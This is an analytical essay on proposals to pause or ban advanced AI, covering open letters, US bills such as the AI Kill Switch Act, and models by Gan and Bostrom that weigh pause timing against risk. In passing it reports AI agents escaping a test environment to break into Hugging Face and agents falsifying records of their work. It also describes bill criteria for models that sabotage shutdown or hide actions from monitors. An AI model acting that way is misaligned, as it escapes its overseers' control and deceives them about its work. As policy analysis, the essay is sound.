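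Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won a Fields Medal in July, hopes to find a way to understand the goals themselves. At the end of July he said he would join OpenAI because he thought a lab was the best place to work on AI safety (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). In September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* quotes him as saying that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence".

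In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) argues that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's foundations precisely and rigorously. Tsimerman asks how to look at the "pile of numbers" inside a neural network and work out what it has learned and how it makes decisions. An answer would help where proof checkers can't, because people could examine a system's aims instead of inferring them from its behaviour.

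The institute will be based in the San Francisco Bay Area, near many AI companies, and will run seminars and working groups like a university department. To save time, it will sometimes publish results as blog posts or lecture notes without waiting for peer review. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027. If superintelligence arrives as early as Paul Christiano thinks possible, the institute will have very little time. AI could speed up its proofs, but mathematicians would first have to decide what to prove.

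## Who has called for a halt, and what would each proposal stop?

Jacob Tsimerman's institute may not have the time it needs, and a halt is the most direct way to provide it. People were calling for a halt well before AI proved any famous theorem, but their proposals are quite different, and those in the best-known letter from inside the labs would not stop anything.

### The six-month letter

In March 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. They asked every lab to stop training models "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree to it quickly. They also asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization",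 a question quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

Labs could have kept selling their existing models. After the pause, they could also have resumed training without showing their next models were safe, because the signers set a minimum length for the pause but no condition for ending it. A six-month pause starting that April would have ended nearly two years before any model reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad.

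The letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Musk now leads a lab, xAI, and said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a similar position in February. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects these remarks. None of them was a commitment, because each depended on conditions that didn't exist.

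On 25 March 2026, Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would limit the supply of compute but not how labs use the compute they have. If a lab found a way to train the same model with half the chips, it would gain as much as if it had doubled its data centres.

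### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It says the prohibition should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it. An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would therefore not cover a system that only proves theorems, however well it did so.

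More than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed by the launch. Signatures later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The signers include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety counts five Nobel laureates among them and notes that critics used to dismiss such worries for lacking scientific and public support.

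The signers don't all read the sentence the same way. Russell told reporters that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The prohibition could also be a safety requirement if it works like the rule for new medicines, which a company may not sell until trials have shown they are safe. But a regulator decides when a medicine has passed, and the Statement doesn't appoint anyone to decide when scientists agree or the public has bought in.

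The scientific condition is far from met. Nate Soares, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says experts are divided over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent. Even if all the pessimists accepted the lower range, experts would only be agreeing on a risk far higher than anyone accepts from a bridge.

### What the lab employees asked for

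*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is not a call to stop, though it is easy to mistake for one. By 2 August, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, according to Willison. The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

The employees warn that once AI automates its own research, progress may outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Society may then need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist. The employees ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international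 coordination to pace automated research* notes that this is not a call for a stop or a pause.

The signers disagree about whether to use such tools to slow AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite opposing a stop, and promised to fight any pause that threatened to become permanent. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

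On the first evening, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. These figures are rough, as they are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than other staff.

Soares accused the employees of "softpedaling". He objected to phrases such as "may need" and doubted that security measures would be much use against self-improving machines. Mowshowitz would also have gone further, but he defended the wording because people could sign the statement without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. The wording was probably good tactics, but it makes the number of signatures poor evidence of how many lab employees would support a halt.

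Within seven weeks, Amodei went further, urging companies in a September essay to slow frontier development, and major developers backed him, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

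The prohibition would apply to anyone who develops or deploys superintelligence. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set two tests, and a system that meets either one counts as superintelligence:

- **Breadth:** its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it so that they would.
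- **Takeover:** it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The pause would apply to advanced AI development more generally and last until a new federal regulator was working and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Nobody can say how long the pause would last. A president who disliked regulation could prolong it by leaving the regulator without staff, though AI companies would have a strong interest in getting the regulator running.

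The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of independent experts. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. If anyone built a superintelligence anyway, it would supervise the system's destruction.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government could dissolve them. The United States would also seek agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide and would use export controls to hinder its development abroad.

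Some lab employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry sets its own rules based on how much risk it is willing to take.

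The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled it, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) rated its chances of passing the Republican-controlled Congress as poor. President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

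### Would the act ban a theorem prover?

A pure theorem prover, which only returns proofs, wouldn't meet the takeover test because it can't plan or carry out anything in the world. It's less clear whether it meets the breadth test. Most people would call mathematics one domain, and on that reading even the best prover ever built would be legal. But the test also includes the word "tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that a system able to settle hundreds of problems, from geometry to number theory, outperforms people at a broad range of tasks.

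The phrase about easy modification is harder to apply. A prover trained from scratch only on formal proofs would have to be retrained almost from the beginning to become a general system. But today's best provers are general language models. If a lab added software to one of them to block every output except Lean code, an engineer could remove that software in an afternoon, so the prover would be illegal whenever the underlying model was. If the conversion instead took three months and $10 million of further training, it is unclear whether a court would call that easy.

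For a general model that also proves theorems, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, the proofs add at most one domain to the count, so its status depends on its other abilities and on which humans it is compared with. For example, a model might do better than a typical adult on 85 of 100 varied tasks, but better than the best specialists on only 30.

| Definition | Is the model superintelligent? |
|---|---|
| The Statement's | No, because it doesn't outperform the best specialists on 70 tasks |
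| The bill's breadth test, if "human" means a typical adult | Yes, because 85 tasks out of 100 are surely a broad range |
| The bill's breadth test, if "human" means the best specialists | Unclear, because 30 out of 100 may or may not be a broad range |

If the comparison is with a typical adult, the act would probably outlaw models that companies already sell. The sponsors don't seem to intend that, since Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs.

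The sponsors' wording would ban AI that can "match or exceed" human ability, including a system exactly as good as people. Fortune and Roll Call both describe the ban as covering AI that "exceeds" human ability, which would leave such a system legal. Roll Call points out that superintelligence usually means something beyond artificial general intelligence, the name for AI that equals human reasoning, but the sponsors' wording would prohibit both.

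Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. A test based on capacity would cover every chatbot, because any model that can write a convincing lie has some capacity to deceive. A narrower test, based on a tendency to deceive without being asked, would still cover the agents that falsified records of their work in July.

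A bill's full text usually defines such terms more precisely than a summary does. This one would need to, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and an engineer facing 20 years in prison would challenge a vague one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a much milder bill on 23 July in response to the break-in at Hugging Face. Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

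The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the model down. The act covers models that took more than $100 million worth of compute to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. It doesn't limit what anyone may train, so a lab could comply with it while building a superintelligence.

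The government could order a shutdown only after the Secretary of Homeland Security had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds, and none of them counts if it happens during structured testing:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
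- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last kind is so broad that it might include a coding agent that games its tests while working for a paying customer, even though people could still correct the agent or switch it off.

A company that received an order could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. That is about 5 per cent of what Meta expects to spend on capital investment in 2026, so a rich company that thought it was close to superintelligence might pay.

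It isn't clear that the bill would have covered the incident that prompted it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. The bill exempts red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had escaped theirs. But it also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. One of the two models involved was unreleased and so had no customers. Read literally, the revenue threshold would exclude any new model, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The Secretary could fix some of this, since the bill provides for yearly updates to its definitions of covered companies and models.

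An emergency order would also have come too late, because OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, about a week after the attack had faded. A different provision might have helped more. It would require the Secretary to consider making companies throttle or suspend a model when there is credible evidence that an incident is coming, and OpenAI had received an alert about the agents on 27 June.

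### The proposals and the proofs

| Proposal | What it would stop | Until when | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months had passed | The labs, or governments if they refused |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it | Not specified |
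| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building new AI data centres | Congress passed a law to protect the public | US government |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Nothing in advance; a model could be shut down after an incident | Not specified | Department of Homeland Security |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026: prohibition | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Permanent, unless Congress repealed it | New AI department |
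| The same act: pause | Developing advanced AI | The new department was working and had set its rules | Unclear until the department existed |

Other proposals include Paul Christiano's call for labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep them secret, a draft international treaty, and the limit on AI capabilities that OpenAI's leaders suggested on 30 November.

The 2023 letter, the Statement and the data centre bill all predate 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The Kill Switch Act and *Pacing the Frontier* appeared within ten days of the Jacobian counterexample in July, but neither cites it. The Act was a response to Hugging Face, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about automated AI research. But one signer, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, mentioned "frontier math breakthroughs" in a personal comment, alongside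 AI's achievements in software engineering and science.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, five days before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. They too cited the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. When they unveiled the bill later that month, Sanders compared the danger to Chernobyl and a global pandemic.

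People began to connect mathematics with a halt much more directly after the Riemann proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that for three decades people had named the hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 per cent. That uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce some that is. He thinks the methods behind the proof should work on anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself.

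That is a reason to act sooner, but it doesn't favour one proposal over another. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded to the proof by asking Congress for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, the same two measures that Sanders and Casar had proposed two months earlier.

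## Would a halt make people safer?

If a halt took effect tomorrow and every lab in every country obeyed it, people would keep the AI they already have, and nobody would train anything more capable. Whether this made people safer would depend on what they did with the time and on how development resumed.

### What people could do with the time

Researchers could use a halt to work on alignment. Paul Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites the view of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that slower progress could give researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment, test models and study what happens inside them.

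But extra time helps only if researchers use it to reduce the risk. A year's pause would cut a 20 per cent risk of disaster to 10 per cent if that year's research halved the risk, but only to 19 per cent if the research removed a twentieth of it. Nobody has measured how much safety research achieves, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

Governments could use a halt to write rules, staff regulators and decide who may command very capable systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the objection that people need to work only on alignment beforehand, because an aligned superintelligence could solve all the other problems. That may be true of curing a disease, but it is much less convincing for the distribution of power, because whoever controls the superintelligence would decide which problems it solves and for whom.

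Supporters of a halt also argue that people can lift an unnecessary pause but can't undo a permanent loss of control. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doubts that lifting a pause would be so easy. The people in charge could keep postponing its end until it became a ban in practice. A later generation could still repeal the ban, whereas nobody could reverse extinction. But repeal would come too late for anyone who, during the ban, had died of something superintelligence could have cured.

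Stopping may also get harder. The more companies and governments depend on AI, the more they will lose from a halt, and an AI system that has copied itself to other computers may be impossible to recall. However, people might expect a clear warning while they can still act. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan accepted that his optimism assumes such a warning. He thought that if none came, it would most likely be because people hadn't done enough to look for one.

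In August, OpenAI said its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, and it paused internal uses of the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, this was the first time an AI company had publicly said it was limiting its internal use of a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month. So a lab can respond to a warning while it is still in control, but holding back one model for a few weeks is far easier than stopping a whole industry.

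### Lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would eventually prevent all these deaths, each year of delay would result in about 62 million more deaths, roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. A one-year pause would therefore have to reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. If superintelligence would prevent only half the deaths, half that reduction would be enough.

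This is a serious drawback, but a halt doesn't have to stop medical research. Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to pause advanced AI, argues that "controllable AI tools" could still bring scientific breakthroughs (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Zuckerberg unintentionally gives an example in *The Future is for Everyone* when he says that Biohub, which he co-founded, has released models of cells and proteins that already help scientists design drugs. A prohibition on superintelligence would not affect such tools. A pause on all advanced AI would hinder research more, because it would also hold back the general models that many scientists use.

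Narrower tools might not be enough to slow ageing, where Bostrom expects the largest gains. But he points out that if people could expect death rates to fall greatly without superintelligence, they could reasonably wait much longer for it. The more medicine can achieve with today's AI, the less people would lose from a halt.

### Who would be exempt?

Zuckerberg's essay, published on 10 August, opposes making AI safe by concentrating power. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* describes his example of a superintelligent lawyer. Someone who had the only one would win every case, whatever its merits, but courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

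A halt with exemptions could produce the first situation. Suppose a law stops every company from training more capable models but lets the defence ministry continue. Two years later, the ministry might have the only superintelligent system in the country, and outsiders would know little about it. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push AI towards destructive uses, weaken democratic oversight and make an AI-assisted coup more likely. Even without exemptions, the authority enforcing a halt would need considerable powers.

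However, if a halt actually covered everyone, nobody would get the lawyer, so Zuckerberg's argument is much stronger against a partial halt than against a complete one.

Zuckerberg's alternative, giving superintelligence to everyone, also assumes that people can control it. Platformer makes this criticism of his essay and adds that he never explains how his approach would deal with a harm that people can't learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic. (The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta.) Aguirre pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times.

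Zuckerberg proposes monitoring if labs achieve recursive self-improvement. But Platformer reports that he treats a precaution as a hazard if it delays American releases by even a month. It is hard to see how anyone could follow that rule and still act on what the monitoring found.

Giving everyone the same company's AI might not spread power very far either. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that people need open AI systems to defend themselves against AI-powered hacking. But he told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit.

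### The danger of holding a model and the danger of advancing

Gan's model can be used to compare the risks of pausing and continuing. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group.

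Gan divides the danger into two parts, and safety research reduces both. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability, and it builds up for as long as the model exists. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far ability advances, however long that takes. For a mountaineer, state hazard would be the risk of staying another night at altitude, and step hazard would be the risk of climbing to the next camp.

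The two add up to a total hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 per cent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.386.

The hardest test for a pause is to assume that safety research achieves nothing. If the lab stops for 12 months at the start, it holds the first model for that time. This model isn't very dangerous, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so the pause adds 0.0282 to H.

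Meanwhile the lab's computing power doubles every six months, so it restarts with four times as much. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the lab now advances twice as fast as before. Its lead over the original schedule shrinks later, but it gets through the most dangerous stages in about three quarters of the usual time. Spending less time with those models reduces H by 0.201. On balance H falls by 0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 per cent.

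In Gan's scenario, the sudden jump in AI progress after a pause makes people slightly safer, because it shortens the time they are exposed to dangerous models. Critics of pausing worry that an overhang of chips and better methods will build up during a pause and cause such a jump. In the scenario, the climb to the final milestone takes about 11 months after a 12-month pause, instead of 18 without one, so the pause delays the milestone by only about five months.

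That result assumes that advancing twice as fast is twice as dangerous per month, which may well be false. Under that assumption, the faster climb lasts half as long and carries the same total step hazard. But if a lab in a hurry skipped tests or missed a fault before training the next model, the monthly danger would more than double. Step hazard makes up half of the original 1.386, or about 0.69, so a hurried climb that made it a quarter larger would erase the pause's whole benefit. A halt that also stopped the growth of computing power, as the data centre bill would help to do, would make the jump smaller, though better methods could still accumulate.

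If the pause begins later, it avoids somewhat more risk, but the danger of the model on hold grows much faster. By month 12.8, that model is more than nine times as dangerous to hold as the first one, and the risk of holding it cancels out the risk avoided. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause that begins after that increases the risk.

Slowing AI development may affect safety differently from halting it. One proposal in Gan's comparison would reserve most compute for customers and safety research, leaving 7.7 per cent for making models more capable. If the safety research achieved nothing, this would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer with each dangerous model it developed along the way.

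### When safety research works

A pause does far more good if safety research is useful. In the main version of the scenario, a month of ordinary safety research, using 5 per cent of the lab's compute, removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. During a pause, the lab can move its capability-research compute to safety research, which makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. If it instead gives all its compute to customers, safety knowledge grows at half the usual speed. A law that only forbids training would allow this, so much of the pause could be wasted.

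With the extra safety research, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, provided the lab then keeps to its original pace. Most of the benefit comes from what researchers learn, since a pause of the same length without useful research cuts the risk by only about five percentage points.

However, Gan chose the 8.3 per cent figure so that a year's pause with ordinary safety research would bring the risk down to about 40 per cent, because the AI Futures Project had judged that a strict system of safety assessments would bring it down to that level. The model therefore shows what follows if the group's judgement is right, but it isn't evidence that the judgement is right.

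The 75 per cent starting risk is also a judgement, and a high one. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent for their own versions of the question. If the starting risk is 10 per cent and all else stays the same, the pause reduces it to about 1 per cent with useful research and to just under 9 per cent with useless research. The model also leaves out rivals and any danger after the final milestone, and it assumes that labs obey.

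Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on the danger in any month and a delay of no more than a year. In the scenario, safety research would have to make the last model 57 times less dangerous to hold. Even with all compute devoted to safety, that would take 17 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

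One policy could keep them if research were at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. The lab would spend a year entirely on safety research, then advance at its original pace while putting all its spare compute into more safety research. In the worst case the policy allows for, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 per cent. But customers would get no service for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine any AI company accepting that. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, a much cheaper version would be enough.

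### Risky surgery

Bostrom weighs the danger from AI against the ordinary deaths it might prevent. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because he expects everyone now alive to die eventually without superintelligence. A patient might sensibly accept a dangerous operation, or wait a while for a better surgeon.

His simplest model counts only the years that people now alive can expect to live. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it increases life expectancy whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below about 97 per cent.

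The startling result depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. Both limits also come from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, and most supporters of a pause want neither option.

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. A year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk. About 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, but half of them would have died anyway if people had launched superintelligence at the start. The wait therefore costs only about 1.25 points and is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, until waiting costs more than it saves. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays for a range of cases,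 including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

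A higher starting risk makes waiting more worthwhile. The longest delays come when research is slow but still useful. If research achieves nothing, there is no point in waiting for it, and if it is very fast, the danger soon falls far enough to end the wait.

Bostrom's formula also implies that if the risk starts above about 19 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch once it reaches that level. Many people would be horrified by a plan with nearly a one-in-five chance of everyone dying. The formula gives this result because it includes only the deaths of everyone now alive, with no added weight for the end of humanity.

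### Whose lives count?

Younger people should want a longer delay. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the same formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and about 14 years for someone with 70. Bostrom adds that people who are sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a government that gave priority to the worst off should wait less.

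The answer changes much more if future generations count. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of this paper, and says that other considerations would matter in deciding what is best overall. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, ordinary deaths don't count, and the only drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay in the same example is about 38 years, and people should launch only when the risk from AI has fallen below 1 per cent.

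McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reached a similar conclusion without choosing particular numbers. Delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is more dangerous than the other threats to human survival combined. If those threats, such as engineered diseases, are worse, delay tends to increase the total risk, because a superintelligence that people controlled could help prevent them.

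Even among people now alive, the answer depends on how they value the distant future. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 50 per cent risk and no safety progress, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the best choice is never to launch, because most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Someone who finds one of these answers obvious has probably made an assumption about values without noticing.

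Bostrom's models show that a short pause needs much less justification than a permanent ban. Under most of the assumptions he considers, the best delay is between zero and a few years. He doesn't claim that the models support a particular policy.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

If researchers need stronger models to learn how to make them safe, an early pause could waste time on systems that will soon be obsolete. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once artificial general intelligence exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use its help. He imagines very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly until the system exists and pause before its full deployment.

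Gan tests this idea by assuming that, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive. Pausing at the very start is still best, because what researchers learn early protects people from then on. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of that early knowledge also stops being useful. The best time to begin is then month 9.2, but waiting until then reduces the final risk by only a little, from 30 to 27 per cent.

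Bostrom and Gan differ partly because they make different assumptions about the danger of keeping a finished AI system in the lab during a pause. Bostrom's main model attaches no particular danger to keeping it there while people study it, though he allows that the world might become more dangerous around the time such systems appear, which would favour a shorter pause. In Gan's model, the danger of keeping a system in the lab grows as the system becomes more capable. Gan's assumption looks more realistic, at least until labs become much better at containing what they test, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI.

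### Pause now or later?

In his November debate with Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo said that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. At the start of the episode, Patel gave one reason for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that society needs a plan that makes sense even if Erdil's lower estimate of the danger is right.

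People may accept only so many pauses. If governments stopped AI development for a year, businesses lost money and nothing terrible happened, voters might conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another when the danger was greater. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. The six-month pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 would have given researchers time to study models at the level of GPT-4, which could not have done what the Hugging Face attackers did.

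Support for a pause may not run out in this way, though. The campaign gained supporters after the labs ignored the 2023 letter, even though the absence of a catastrophe might have discredited the signers. By September 2026, members of Congress were proposing a ban. But ignoring the letter cost nobody money, so the campaign's growth is weak evidence of how voters would react to a pause that had cost them money. A first pause could also make a second one easier if governments used it to train inspectors and learn which rules worked.

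Waiting until everyone understands the danger is also risky, because a disaster might be what convinces them. Waiting could also leave one lab to decide at the last minute whether to stop. In the more hopeful ending of Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*, developers stop on their own just in time to solve alignment. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in 2025 that this was a "terrifying path" and that people shouldn't aim for it.

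A late pause would also require precise timing. In one version of Gan's scenario, safety research improves with stronger models but early knowledge fades, and a regulator sets a fairly loose limit on monthly danger. A year-long pause can keep danger within that limit only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8, a window of about ten weeks. If it begins earlier, what researchers learn doesn't protect people well enough from the final models, and if it begins later, the lab has already broken the limit. Forecasters don't agree on which decade the scenario's 18 months will fall in.

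Governments could agree now on what would trigger a pause instead of choosing a date for one. One possible trigger is the point from which Gan starts counting, when AI fully automates software engineering. If that is still many years away, as Erdil's forecast suggests, nobody would have to give up anything in the meantime. If Kokotajlo is right that AI will probably automate all of AI research in 2027, governments may have only months to agree on a trigger and prepare for what follows.

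## Could a halt be agreed, measured and enforced?

A trigger for a pause would be useful only if rival governments wanted to respect it, could tell when AI had reached it, and could catch anyone who ignored it.

### Why rivals might agree

Many critics think no agreement would hold, because each country does better by racing, no matter what its rival does. Roussel and colleagues test that claim with their model of two rival states. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but readers can check the model's algebra for themselves.

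Each state either races or pauses. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and C is the harm both states suffer if it does. A winner that paused runs no such risk, because it took the time to make its system safe. If the winner takes everything, losing to a state that keeps control is worth 0.

If two equally capable states make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. In one of the paper's cases, racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance to about 82 per cent, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The table gives one state's payoffs for three values of C.

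| This state | Its rival | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

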